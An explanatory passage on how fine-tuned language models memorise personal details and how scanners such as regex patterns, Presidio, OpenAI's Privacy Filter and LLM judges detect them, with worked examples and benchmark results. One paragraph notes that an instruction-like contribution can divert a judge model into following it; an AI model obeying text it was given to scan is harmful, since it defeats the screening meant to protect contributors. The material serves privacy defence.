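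Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, examined details and phrases that are simply common. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because the name is a frequent placeholder, whether or not it memorised that sentence. They therefore divide the probability of a continuation s after its true opening p by its average probability after other openings:

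P(s | p) / P(s)

A ratio near 1 means that the model would write the continuation after almost any text. In two families of pre-trained models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that an earlier test would have labelled memorised failed this stricter test.

None of these three studies tested fine-tuning, which Luo and colleagues leave to future work. Fine-tuning often passes over a small dataset many times, so it could leave a stronger trace of each record than pre-training does. But the same objections apply to any experiment that counts correct answers.

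### Does comparison with the base model settle it?

Both fine-tuning studies compared the fine-tuned model with the base model on the same prompts, which answers part of the criticism. If the base model can derive an address from a name, that counts toward its success rate, and subtracting that rate removes those cases. The eight-point gain in Furukawa and Oprea's name-only test is therefore better evidence than the 15.85%.

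The comparison doesn't fully rule out guessing, because fine-tuning can also make a model better at it. After seeing a thousand invented email addresses, a model could learn which providers they use and how they combine names with digits. It would then make better guesses about anyone in a similar dataset, including people it had never seen. It could also learn which cities are common in the data without learning who lives where. Furukawa and Oprea partly allow for this when they rank cities and birth dates, by marking down candidates that the fine-tuned model also favours when the prompt names nobody. They don't make this adjustment for email addresses. They also don't report a test on invented users left out of the training data, which would show how much the guessing had improved.

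Their results contain some evidence that the gain is more than better guessing. With a short summary of the person's problem in the prompt, fine-tuning raised the share of email addresses among the top five candidates by 13.84 percentage points in a 14-billion-parameter model and by 4.78 points in the 7-billion-parameter model, but the share fell slightly in a 3-billion-parameter model. A model of that size should be able to learn a few simple patterns for addresses, so it should have improved too if those patterns explained the gain. Birth dates provide further evidence, because no one can work them out from a name. Given the person's own record, the fine-tuned model produced the right date in 2.56% of cases, while the base model never did. The effect is small but difficult to explain without memorisation, unless those records often revealed the person's age.

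The study by Szep and colleagues has a similar gap. They found that fine-tuned models gave the true names in the discharge summaries much higher probabilities than base models did. But a model trained on thousands of such summaries also learns where names go and which ones are common, which would raise the probability of names in summaries it wasn't trained on. A name can also occur twice in the same summary, and if the first occurrence is in the prompt, the model can copy it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues prevented this in their essay test by starting the prompt after the previous occurrence of the detail, a step that Szep and colleagues don't describe.

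The most direct way to test whether a model has memorised a record is to train one model with the record and another without it, then compare them. Tiwari and colleagues describe this standard, called counterfactual memorisation, as robust but often too expensive, since it requires training many extra models. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model has memorised a text only if it predicts the text better than a model trained without it does at any point in training. The paper gives "Good morning" as an example of a phrase that simpler tests wrongly count as memorised, since a model can often predict it from the time of day.

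Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use a cheaper version. They split a dataset in half at random, fine-tune one model on each half, and measure how much more probability a model gives to a detail from its own half than the other model does. For a detail of n tokens, the average advantage is

(1/n) Σₜ [log P_own(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − log P_other(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)]

Both models learn the same address patterns and common cities, so these cancel out, leaving what is specific to the records that only one model saw.

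In one experiment, researchers mixed a few unusual examples into 2,000 examples about invented job applicants. Each unusual example contained a question about an applicant's favourite number. The answer was a random four-digit number that appeared only in the response, so no cue or pattern could help the models predict it. Yet the models' scores separated numbers in the training data from unseen ones almost perfectly, even though the researchers had stopped training when the models did best on unseen data. Fine-tuned models can therefore memorise details in responses, and the criticism about cues can't explain this result.

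Even if a model has memorised the numbers, people may not be able to extract them. If a six-token detail has an average advantage of 1 natural-log unit per token, the fine-tuned model gives it about 400 times the probability that the other model does. That is clear evidence of memorisation, but if the other model's probability was one in a million, the fine-tuned model still has only about four chances in ten thousand of producing the detail.

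### What makes a model retain a detail

Repetition only partly accounts for what a model memorises. Szep and colleagues found that the number of times a name occurred in the discharge summaries explained less than 24% of the variance in how often Llama 3.2 1B produced it. Names in the letters' headers were among the most frequent details, but the model memorised them only when the team made each training step about ten times larger. This analysis accepted a match with any name in the dataset, so guesses of common surnames may have made the result less accurate.

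Furukawa and Oprea found no consistent relationship either. They point out that each detail in their data occurred fewer than ten times, while earlier studies that found a strong relationship included details that occurred up to 100 times. Volunteer-written data is probably more like theirs, since few contributors would mention the same patient dozens of times. A project shouldn't assume that a detail is safe because it occurs only once or twice.

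Memorisation depends more on whether the model has another way to get the answer right. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models to give each job applicant's portal number, which followed from other facts in the file by a rule the text never stated. When the rule was easy, the models learned it within a few passes over the data and memorised almost nothing. When it was too hard, they could reduce their loss only by linking each number to the applicant's name and ID, and memorisation increased. Most phone numbers and birth dates are like the hard case, because nothing else in a contribution determines them.

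Memorisation also depends on how long training lasts. Developers usually stop when the loss on held-back data no longer falls. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that memorisation kept rising after this point and levelled off only after about ten times as many passes through the data. Stopping at this point prevented much of the memorisation but not all, and it helped least with rare details in otherwise predictable text. They also found more memorisation with smaller datasets and larger training steps. Many community datasets are small, which gives their maintainers another reason to find personal details before training.

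Studies conflict on whether larger models reveal more of the details they were fine-tuned on. In Furukawa and Oprea's experiments, fine-tuning increased disclosure more in larger models. Szep and colleagues found that exact completions rose in the four models with up to 3 billion parameters and fell in the three larger ones. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that size had no consistent effect if training stopped on time. The teams differed in where the details appeared and how they trained the models. Furukawa and Oprea updated all the weights on responses full of personal details, while Szep and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on responses with the details masked. Either difference could explain the conflict, so a developer can't assume that a model is too small or too large to memorise personal details.

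Later training can also change what a model reveals. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports that further training on factual questions containing no personal information made email addresses that models had already memorised easier to extract. This happened in three models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. The addresses came from the Enron archive, a public collection of a US company's emails. The experiment also included addresses that the models had never seen, and they produced none of these at any stage, so better guessing can't explain the increase. The study covered only English email addresses from one company and did not test details learned through fine-tuning. Still, a developer who tests a model for leaks and then trains it further, even on harmless data, needs to test it again.

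## How does a scanner find personal information in text?

Scanners match patterns, recognise names, label every token, or pass the text to a general language model. The methods that need the least computation use only the form of a word or number. Those that need more also use the surrounding text, which helps them distinguish a customer's name from a film star's.

Suppose a contributor submits this request to an instruction dataset:

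> Please make this email more polite: "Mr Haddad, I've been waiting for my refund since 3 May. Put it on card 4000 0566 5566 5556 or call me on 212-555-0147. For your records, I was born on 2 July 1984. I'm the vet who delivered the zoo's twin elephants, so I haven't got time to chase you. Ingrid Solheim"

Both people are fictional, and the card number is one that payment companies use for testing. The email names Haddad and Solheim and gives her birth date, phone number and card number. The remark about the elephants also identifies her, because such births are so rare that a news search would probably reveal the vet's name. An ideal scanner would mark all of this and leave 3 May unmarked.

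### Patterns and checksums

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes the form of a piece of text. This one describes a simple email address:

`[a-z0-9._-]+@[a-z0-9-]+\.[a-z]+`

The square brackets list the permitted characters, and the plus sign means "one or more of these". The pattern matches a run of letters, digits, dots, underscores or hyphens, then an @ sign, then a run of letters, digits or hyphens, then a dot and more letters. It finds ingrid@example.com. In ingrid@mail.example.com it stops too early and leaves ".com" unmarked, and it misses "ingrid at example dot com".

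The refund email contains no email address, but a similar pattern finds the phone number:

`\d{3}-\d{3}-\d{4}`

In the pattern `\d{3}-\d{3}-\d{4}`, `\d` stands for any digit and the number in braces is the count. The pattern matches 212-555-0147 but not (212) 555 0147, so a scanner needs either a separate pattern for each way people write phone numbers or a more flexible pattern that covers several. Patterns don't work well for names, because "Ingrid Solheim" and "Science Museum" are both just two capitalized words.

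A pattern for 16-digit card numbers also matches many order and parcel numbers. Card numbers, though, contain a built-in check against typing errors. PCI SSC's *How can I validate if a number is a legitimate credit card* (2012), from the card industry's security standards body, describes this check, called the Luhn test. To apply it, a scanner doubles every other digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds up all the digits, including those it didn't double. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10.

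For the short number 47282, the steps are:

| Digit | 4 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled? | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Value to add | 4 | 14 − 9 = 5 | 2 | 16 − 9 = 7 | 2 |

The total is 20, so the number passes. Solheim's card number gives 50 and also passes. A random number has a one in ten chance of passing, so the test removes about 90% of lookalikes. As PCI SSC points out, a pass doesn't show that a bank has issued the card or that the card is active.

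The test can also make a scanner miss a card number that is easy to recover. If Solheim mistypes one digit, the number fails and a scanner that relies on the test ignores it. But anyone who suspects a single typing error has only 16 numbers to try, because for each of the 16 positions, exactly one replacement digit makes the total divisible by 10. A cautious project could therefore also mark failed numbers if the word "card" occurs nearby.

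### Rules for rejecting lookalikes

Most types of numbers have no checksum, so developers write other rules to reject false matches. Subramani and colleagues built such a scanner for their study of pre-training data. Its four detectors cover email addresses, IP addresses, and US and Canadian phone numbers with and without the country code +1.

The scanner's phone pattern requires ten digits not followed by another digit. Without this condition, it could match the first ten digits of a card number typed without spaces. The scanner then checks the 20 characters before the match for words such as "ISBN", "patent", "serial", "tracking" and "claim", which suggest some other kind of number. It also requires some letters in the preceding 50 characters, which rules out long lists of figures. Finally, it checks that the area code exists and that the next three digits are valid, and it rejects well-known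 placeholders such as 123-456-7890. It also rejects 2147483647, which looks like a Dallas phone number but is the largest value that a common type of computer variable can hold.

Solheim's number should pass these checks, since 212 is a New York area code and the words before it are "or call me on". But if she had written "To discuss my claim, call 212-555-0147", the scanner would have discarded a real phone number because of the word "claim". The rule makes sense for web pages full of patents and legal documents, but it could do more harm than good in a dataset of customer emails. A project that borrows such rules should first check them against its own text.

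This scanner would find nothing else in the refund email, because it has no detectors for names, dates or cards. Subramani and colleagues chose patterns partly for speed, because they consider model-based scanners too slow for collections like the Pile, the 383-billion-token dataset they searched. Speed matters much less for contributed data. Microsoft's *Recognizers Development* recommends that a detector take no more than a tenth of a second per 100 tokens. At that rate, a single process would need about 12 years to scan the Pile, but only about four and a half hours to scan OpenAssistant's 161,443 messages if they averaged 100 tokens each.

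### Recognising names

Named-entity recognition uses both context and form to find names of people, places and organisations, and often dates. A model trained on texts in which annotators have marked these items can learn, for instance, that the word after "Mr" is usually a surname and that two capitalised words at the end of an email are usually the sender's name. In the refund email, it would probably label "Haddad" and "Ingrid Solheim" as people, and "3 May" and "2 July 1984" as dates.

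These labels show what kind of thing a name refers to, not whether it is private. Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov (2025), in *SPY*, a synthetic dataset for testing scanners, contrast the sentence "Satya Nadella is CEO of Microsoft Corp." with one that gives an invented woman's home address. An entity model labels both names as people because public and private people had the same label in its training examples. Presidio has the same weakness, according to Savkin and colleagues. They trained another model on examples that marked only private details, and it was much better at distinguishing private information from public.

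Replacing public figures' names with placeholders can spoil good examples in instruction data. If a scanner changes the answer to "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" to "[PERSON]", fine-tuning teaches the model to answer with a placeholder, as it did in Szep and colleagues' experiments.

But a scanner can also ignore too many names. In one SPY text, a marketing coordinator asks for legal advice and mentions an attorney, Emily Brown, and her office address. An entity model marked both women's names. Savkin and colleagues count marking Brown's name as an error because their dataset covers only personal details of the text's author. By the same rule, a scanner should leave Haddad's name in the refund email. A project that wants to protect third parties would want Brown's and Haddad's names marked, so it can't use SPY's answers unchanged to judge a scanner.

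Ordinary words cause errors too. The developers of Equalify, a university project that scans course materials, switched off name, date and place detection because it often flagged technical terms, company names and job titles as personal details. That avoids false alarms, but it would also miss both names in the refund email.

### How Presidio combines several methods

Presidio, the scanner that WildChat's creators used, runs patterns, checksums and a named-entity model on the same text. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* calls each detector a recogniser. A recogniser returns the type of information it found, where the span starts and ends, and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

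Many recognisers come with the software. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists types such as names, emails, phone numbers and bank accounts, plus identity, tax or other official numbers from 11 countries. A project can add its own recognisers, including simple lists of words to mark, such as staff names. The built-in set has some gaps that are easy to overlook. For example, the location type covers cities, regions and countries, but Savkin and colleagues note that it excludes street names and house numbers, so an address such as 14 Mill Lane could remain after its town is removed.

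According to the code in Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference*, Presidio first splits the text into tokens and runs the entity model, then runs every recogniser for the chosen language. If a recogniser includes a checksum, a match that passes gets a score of 1, and one that fails gets a score of 0 and is removed. Next, Presidio raises the scores of matches that have supporting words nearby. It then removes duplicate matches and those below a minimum score, and finally drops any match on an "allow list" of text to keep.

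The scores are not measured probabilities. Whoever writes a pattern chooses its starting score. In Microsoft's *Example 6*, a pattern for US postcodes matches any five digits and starts with a score of only 0.01. If the word "zip" occurs nearby, the default rule changes a score s to

max(s + 0.35, 0.4)

For the postcode, the sum is 0.36, so Presidio raises the score to the minimum of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3, it would mark the number in "My zip code is 90210" but not the one in "The file has 90210 rows". At the default threshold of 0, it would mark both.

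Presidio compares the dictionary forms of words, so "calls" can match "call", but by default it can't use multi-word phrases as context. A project can also supply context that isn't in the text, which is useful for contributions that arrive as structured records. For example, if a submission form has a field named "zip", Presidio can treat that name as a nearby word.

Sometimes two recognisers match the same text. For example, US passport numbers and social security numbers both have nine digits. Presidio removes a duplicate only if both matches have the same type, so one number can end up with two labels. This does little harm if the project will mask the number anyway, but it would inflate a count of the personal information in the dataset.

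Presidio should mark the card number in the refund email with a score of 1, along with the phone number and both names. It should also mark both dates, because its date type covers any date or period. It has no type that covers the elephants. An allow list could leave the names of known public figures unmarked, but it needs care. Its stricter mode exempts only exact matches, while its pattern mode exempts any span that contains a match and ignores capitalization by default. In pattern mode, an entry for "Ann" would therefore also leave "Joanna Smith" unmarked.

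Presidio loads only English recognisers unless its user chooses other languages. A multilingual project has to set up each language and find an entity model for it.

### Labelling every token

A token classifier assigns a label to each token in a text. OpenAI released one, Privacy Filter, in April 2026. Its developers first trained a small generative model to predict the next token. They then replaced the layer that makes these predictions with one that predicts privacy labels, and trained the model on labelled examples.

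Privacy Filter's developers also changed the model to use the text on both sides of each token. A generative model predicts from the preceding text only, but the clue to a number's meaning often comes afterwards, as in "212-555-0147 is my home number".

The model has 1.5 billion parameters, but only 50 million are active for any one token. Each of its eight layers contains 128 small sub-networks, known as experts, and sends each token through four of them. This keeps the computation low enough for a laptop.

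Privacy Filter has eight categories:

| Category | What it covers | In the refund email |
|---|---|---|
| private_person | Names and usernames that identify private people | Haddad, Ingrid Solheim |
| private_date | Birth dates and other dates that identify a private person | 2 July 1984 |
| private_phone | Phone numbers of private people | 212-555-0147 |
| account_number | Card, bank and other account numbers | 4000 0566 5566 5556 |
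| private_address | Specific places linked to a private person | None |
| private_email | Personal email addresses | None |
| private_url | Web and IP addresses that are private or identify a private person | None |
| secret | Passwords, API keys and other credentials | None |

The model combines each category with one of four tags to show where a span starts and ends. B marks the first token of a span, I marks a token inside it, E marks the last token, and S marks a span of a single token. O marks ordinary text. Eight categories with four tags each, plus O, make 33 possible labels. If each word were one token, "Haddad" would get the label S-private_person, and the two words of "Ingrid Solheim" would get B-private_person and E-private_person.

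The model gives all 33 labels a probability for each token. Choosing the most probable label separately for every token can produce nonsense, such as a span that begins but never ends. Suppose that, for "Ingrid", the model gives B a probability of 0.50, S 0.40 and O 0.10. For "Solheim", it gives O 0.36, S 0.34 and E 0.30. The most probable labels are B and O, but B must be followed by I or E. The possible combinations are:

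| "Ingrid" | "Solheim" | Product of probabilities | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | O | 0.180 | No |
| B | E | 0.150 | Yes |
| S | O | 0.144 | Yes |
| S | S | 0.136 | Yes |
| O | O | 0.036 | Yes |
| O | S | 0.034 | Yes |

The table leaves out other invalid pairs. The best valid sequence is B then E, which marks the whole name even though E was the least likely of the three labels for "Solheim".

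A text of 100 tokens has 33¹⁰⁰ possible label sequences, far too many to compare one by one. The Viterbi algorithm instead works from left to right and, for each label the current token could have, keeps only the best valid sequence ending in that label. It can discard the others because any continuation would add the same amount to their scores as to the best one's. This takes at most 33 × 33 = 1,089 comparisons per token, or about 109,000 for the whole text.

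### Trading precision for recall

Privacy Filter's decoder also has six adjustable settings that make certain steps between labels more or less likely, such as starting a span or staying in ordinary text. Leaving out the terms for the start and end of the text, the score of a label sequence y is

Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) + Σₜ bias(yₜ₋₁ → yₜ)

where pₜ(yₜ) is the model's probability for label yₜ at token t, and the bias depends on the settings.

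Suppose the model gives "Haddad" a probability of 0.6 for ordinary text and 0.4 for a single-token name. With no bias, the decoder leaves the name unmarked. A bias of 0.5 towards starting a span multiplies the 0.4 by about 1.65, giving 0.66, so the decoder marks the name. If the model gave "Rose" the same probabilities in "Rose petals stain linen", the decoder would now mark the flower as a name too. The bias therefore raises recall and lowers precision.

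A project that publishes its data would usually prefer higher recall, since it can't withdraw copies that others have already downloaded. But too many false marks damage useful examples or create more work for reviewers. Lowering Presidio's minimum score can also raise recall at the risk of more false marks, though it can't recover a name that no recogniser found.

To change what the model treats as private, a project has to fine-tune it on new examples, because adjusting these settings won't do that. OpenAI did this for a version that separates private details from public ones of the same type, such as the address of a head of state's official residence.

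The released version of Privacy Filter doesn't always follow its own definitions. An example in OpenAI's launch announcement masks a product's launch date as [PRIVATE_DATE], although that date doesn't identify a private person. It also masks a project's file number as [ACCOUNT_NUMBER]. Privacy Filter might therefore mark 3 May in the refund email too.

The model also has difficulty with long conversations. It accepts up to 128,000 tokens, but in each layer a token can draw on only the 128 tokens on either side. If all eight layers work this way, information can travel at most 1,024 tokens. For example, a user might explain that "marigold" means an electricity account number and give the number much later. OpenAI found that the model does worse on such cases as the distance grows, and suggests that its training data contained too few of them. More examples might help at short distances, but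 they couldn't extend the limit.

None of the eight categories covers Solheim's remark about the elephants. A project could add a category for descriptions that reveal who someone is and fine-tune the model on examples, but such descriptions have no common form. One person might be described as the only left-handed goalkeeper in a league, and another as the neighbour who called the fire brigade.

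### Using a general language model as judge

A general language model can act as a scanner if a project gives it the text and describes what to look for. Savkin and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They listed seven types of personal information in the prompt and instructed the model to report only details about the text's author, exclude celebrities and historical figures, and return a separate list for each type, such as names or phone numbers.

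In the refund email, a model following these instructions should find Solheim's name and phone number. The instructions exclude Haddad because he isn't the author. They also have no type for birth dates and none that clearly covers card numbers. A project can change the prompt in a few minutes, with no new training data, to request "anything that would help a stranger work out who these people are". A capable model might then report the elephants, because it can connect a rare birth with news coverage.

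The scanner still has to locate each item the model reports in the text. NAV's *Building custom entity recognition models*, a guide from Norway's labour and welfare administration, warns that language models often give wrong character positions. It recommends asking the model for the exact text instead, which a program can then search for. This fails if the model rewrites "2 July 1984" as "1984-07-02". The search can also match too much. If the model reports "Rose" as someone's name, a simple program will also replace the word where it means the flower.

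Contributions to instruction data create another risk because they are themselves instructions. The refund email starts with "Please make this email more polite", and a weak model might rewrite the email instead of listing the personal details in it. Clear markers around the text reduce this risk but don't remove it, so the program should also check that the answer has the expected form.

A model can also judge doubtful cases that another scanner has found. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 this way when Privacy Filter marked spans that a test dataset had left unlabelled. GPT-5.4 received the whole example and either decided whether the dataset had missed a label or left the case undecided. Human reviewers agreed with all 100 decisions they checked, but they may have been inclined to agree because they saw the model's decision rather than labelling the spans independently. When GPT-5.4 judged whether dataset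 labels that Privacy Filter had missed were correct, agreement was only 85%, and OpenAI did not use those judgments.

The stronger models are usually available only through another company's servers, so using one means sending out text that still contains the personal information. Subramani and colleagues argue against outsourcing human annotation for this reason, and the same objection applies to an outside model. A contract may limit what the provider does with the text, but the contributor may never have agreed to the transfer. A scanner that runs locally, such as Privacy Filter, avoids the transfer.

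Presidio supports both options through an experimental feature that is off by default. Microsoft's *Language Model-based PII/PHI Detection (Experimental Feature)* compares a cloud service that charges by the token with open models that run locally and give users "complete data control". The local option has no usage fee but needs suitable hardware. Its default model has only 1.5 billion parameters, so it is probably less able to infer personal information from a remark about elephants.

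### Layering the methods

On the refund email, the methods should give these results:

| Part of the email | Patterns and checksums | Entity model | Privacy Filter | Language model with a broad prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haddad, Ingrid Solheim | Missed | Marked | Marked | Marked |
| 2 July 1984 | Marked as a date | Marked as a date | Marked as a private date | Marked |
| 212-555-0147 | Marked | Missed | Marked | Marked |
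| 4000 0566 5566 5556 | Marked and checked | Missed | Marked | Marked |
| The vet and the elephants | Missed | Missed | Missed | Possibly marked |
| 3 May | Wrongly marked | Wrongly marked | Possibly marked | Probably left |

The language model has the best results in the table, but the other methods are still needed. A checksum gives the same answer every time and takes almost no compute, while a language model can overlook a number in a long text.

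Using several methods together usually raises recall. If one finds 80% of the personal details and another finds 70%, and their misses are unrelated, together they find

1 − 0.20 × 0.30 = 94%

The real gain from combining methods is likely to be smaller, because the same details tend to be hard for every method. For example, both an entity model and Privacy Filter could miss an unusual surname written without a capital letter. False alarms also add up, because the combined scanner marks everything that any of its parts marks. A project can limit them by automatically accepting matches with a valid checksum and sending weaker matches to a judge or a human reviewer.

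It is sensible to run patterns and checksums first, then an entity model or token classifier, and to mask what they find before passing the text to a language model judge. In the refund email, labels would replace the names, the birth date and both numbers, leaving the judge to assess mainly the remark about the elephants. If the judge runs on another company's servers, that company still receives the one sentence that identifies Solheim. To avoid this, the project has to run the judge on its own computers.

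## How much do scanners miss?

On the test data that suits it best, OpenAI's Privacy Filter misses 2% to 4% of the personal information. In harder tests, it missed at most 4% of email addresses but up to 79% of postal addresses, depending on the surrounding words. Its recall also varies by language. Some apparent misses are disagreements about what counts as personal information. The scores don't measure whether a reader could still identify someone from details the scanner wasn't designed to find.

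### High scores on synthetic text

OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, a public collection of labelled synthetic texts in six languages. The model found 98.0% of the tokens that belonged to personal details, and 94.0% of the tokens it marked were correct. Researchers often combine recall and precision into a single number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

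The F1 score here is 0.960. F1 is convenient for comparing scanners, but it weights recall and precision equally. *ASIRF* (2026), a comparison of Privacy Filter with a rival method, puts recall first on the grounds that a missed value is "a severe compliance failure" and a false alarm is a mild one.

The 98% is also measured per token, and one phone number can contain several tokens. A scanner that masks most of a number gets credit for most of its tokens, even if the last digits remain readable. When OpenAI counted only detections that matched a whole span exactly, F1 fell to 0.926. Its results by language appear to use this stricter count, because their average F1 is the same. Their average recall is about 96%, so by that measure Privacy Filter either misses about 4% of the details or gets their start or end wrong.

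This is still far better coverage than the pattern-based scanner that Subramani and colleagues published in 2023, which couldn't find names at all.

Errors in the dataset's labels also affect the scores. In OpenAI's review of unlabelled spans, GPT-5.4 found about 10,000 missing labels. Excluding those spans raised precision to 96.8% and left recall almost unchanged. But the review covered only text that Privacy Filter had marked, so it couldn't reveal personal details that both the dataset's labels and the scanner had missed.

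### When the surrounding words give no clue

OpenAI also wrote harder tests, which show how much Privacy Filter depends on context. Each of three English test sets had about 1,200 short examples. In one set, a clue came before the detail, as in "This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571". In another, the clue came after it, and in the last there was only the detail itself. The table shows recall:

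| Type of detail | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |
| Email addresses | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Names | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Dates | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Passwords and other secrets | 70.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Addresses | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |

The low scores without a clue are partly reasonable, since a person couldn't be sure what a bare number was either. In a chat, though, the clue is often in another message. If a chatbot asks which phone number to put in a letter, the user may reply with only the number. A project that scans each message separately would miss the clue, so it should scan whole conversations.

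Misses are harder to excuse when the clue comes after the detail, because the model can use later text. It missed 43% of the phone numbers that were described later in the same sentence. It also missed most addresses, even when the clue came first.

Unusual formats cause further misses. Privacy Filter's recall was 67.4% when examples spelled out digits as words, as in "two six eight - seven two two", and 63.1% when there was odd spacing within a detail. It found 97.6% of addresses disguised with "[dot]", but only 56.1% of what it marked in those examples was correct.

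### Disagreement about what counts

Results on SPY, a dataset of synthetic medical and legal questions, show how much a score can depend on definitions. Before tuning, Privacy Filter had a precision of 0.414, a recall of 0.795 and an F1 of 0.545. OpenAI then raised its F1 to 0.879 by fine-tuning it on 1% of SPY's training data, and to 0.962 by using 10%.

Because SPY labels only the author's details, part of the improvement probably came from learning to ignore other people's details. The tuned version could therefore protect third parties less well than the untuned one, despite its much higher score.

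Privacy Filter missed about a fifth of the labelled tokens. The difference in definitions can't explain this low recall, because Privacy Filter should mark the author's details under either definition. OpenAI attributes the misses to SPY's unusual account numbers.

An independent test found lower scores on most other datasets too. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the untuned model on 32 public benchmarks and counted a detail as found only if the start and end were exactly right. These are the results for the six English or mainly English sets that also included GPT-4o, an older general language model from OpenAI:

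| Dataset | Privacy Filter recall | Privacy Filter precision | Privacy Filter F1 | Presidio F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 0.849 | 0.862 | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.543 |
| Nemotron-PII | 0.704 | 0.464 | 0.559 | 0.438 | 0.478 |
| Customer support | 0.841 | 0.462 | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.420 |
| Financial documents | 0.490 | 0.638 | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.576 |
| SPY, medical | 0.818 | 0.324 | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.702 |
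| SPY, legal | 0.814 | 0.314 | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.587 |

Privacy Filter beat Presidio on all of these datasets. Its F1 on PII-Masking-300k was 0.855, lower than the 0.926 that OpenAI reports for whole spans, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Uppala used a sample of 2,000 texts and OpenAI had first corrected some labels with automatic rules. On the financial documents, Privacy Filter missed half of the labelled details. Many of the missed details were employers' names and descriptions of benefits, which its eight categories don't cover.

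GPT-4o did better on the medical, legal and financial texts, finding 94.9% of the details in the medical questions against Privacy Filter's 81.8%. It did worse on the more regular synthetic texts, which Uppala attributes to errors in marking exactly where a detail starts or ends. Marking an extra word affects the score more than privacy, but the reverse is true when the scanner leaves out part of a name.

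Hsu and Berlin, who work at Cisco and developed a competing scanner, measured how labels affect scanner scores in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026). They wrote detailed definitions for 12 types of identifier, had a language model relabel two benchmarks using those definitions, and scored the same scanner outputs against the old and new labels. Their own scanner's recall for social security numbers was 23.7% with the old labels and 92.3% with the new ones.

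The old labels included many codes with nothing in the surrounding text to show what they were. For example, the benchmark labelled the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number. Ignoring that code may be reasonable, but the benchmark counts it as a miss. The new labels are also imperfect. Two other language models checked a sample of the labels that Hsu and Berlin's method had removed from that benchmark, and their judgments matched the removal only about 70% of the time.

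The same study is somewhat reassuring about common identifiers. Hsu and Berlin set each scanner's threshold so that it falsely flagged any given type in at most 0.1% of 100,000 WildChat conversations. At that setting, Privacy Filter detected an email address in about 99% of the texts that contained one on both benchmarks, and a phone number in about 95% on one and 87% on the other. In a release of a million similar conversations, this setting would produce at most about 1,000 false flags per type. However, recognising that a text contains a phone number is easier than finding every phone number in it.

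### Languages other than English

In another of OpenAI's tests, where each example again gave the clue before the detail, recall was 95.6% in English but ranged from 71.5% in Turkish to 82.1% in Korean across 11 other languages. OpenAI reports 86.3% elsewhere for what appears to be the same set of English examples, perhaps because it counted them differently. The comparison between languages is therefore more useful than the exact percentages. On a separate set of synthetic texts, recall ranged from 80.1% in Hausa to 93.1% in Portuguese.

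Hsu and Berlin's scanner had the same problem as Privacy Filter. It recognised at least 96% of texts with card, social security or tax numbers in six European languages, but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu. They counted only cases in which the old and new labels agreed, so differing definitions can't explain the gap.

Uppala found a much steeper fall for names in general text, where Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. These scores exaggerate the problem, because the texts resemble encyclopaedia entries and news, in which many names belong to public figures that Privacy Filter is supposed to ignore. But that applies to English as well, so it doesn't explain why the scores were so much lower in Persian and Ukrainian. Uppala suspects that the model was trained on too little text in those scripts. OpenAI, by contrast, measured a recall of 85.6% in Arabic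 and 89.0% in Russian on its synthetic texts. A multilingual project can't rely on either set of results and needs to test a sample of its own contributions in each language.

A few hundred labelled examples may be enough to improve a scanner as well as test it. Uppala fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, on customer-support texts in French, German and Spanish. With 100 labelled examples per language, it outperformed the untuned Privacy Filter in all three. On PII-Masking-300k, it needed about 500 to do so. Some of this gain must come from learning each dataset's labelling conventions, which is useful for a project that labels its own examples.

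### Essays, tutoring sessions and phone calls

The tests so far used mostly synthetic text. CRAPII, a collection of 22,688 student essays from an online course, is closer to what volunteers might write. Ji, Shen and colleagues, in *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data*, compared several scanners on 13,613 of the essays. They looked for students' names, email addresses, phone numbers and personal web addresses, and required exact matches:

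| Scanner | Recall | Precision | Details missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, basic name model | 71.0% | 15.1% | 838 | 11,597 |
| Presidio, stronger name model | 83.7% | 20.9% | 472 | 9,153 |
| Azure | 92.1% | 24.6% | 228 | 8,160 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a prompt | 77.8% | 65.9% | 642 | 1,163 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 95.9% | 60.4% | 119 | 1,817 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned, plus a second check | 80.2% | 88.9% | 572 | 289 |

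The essays contained about 2,900 labelled details, fewer than one for every four essays. When personal information is this rare, even a scanner that is usually right about ordinary text produces many false alarms. CRAPII's name labels also cover only students, so marking the author of a book quoted in an essay would not count as a correct detection.

Fine-tuning made the biggest difference. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini missed more personal details than Azure did, and more than Presidio did with the stronger name model. After fine-tuning on a quarter of the essays, it missed the fewest of any scanner.

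For the last row, Ji and colleagues had another fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o-mini check each mark and reject the wrong ones. It removed 84% of the false alarms but also rejected 453 correct marks. Such a check cannot find details the scanner missed, so it can only lower recall. A project that uses a language model to review doubtful marks should therefore test how many correct ones the model rejects.

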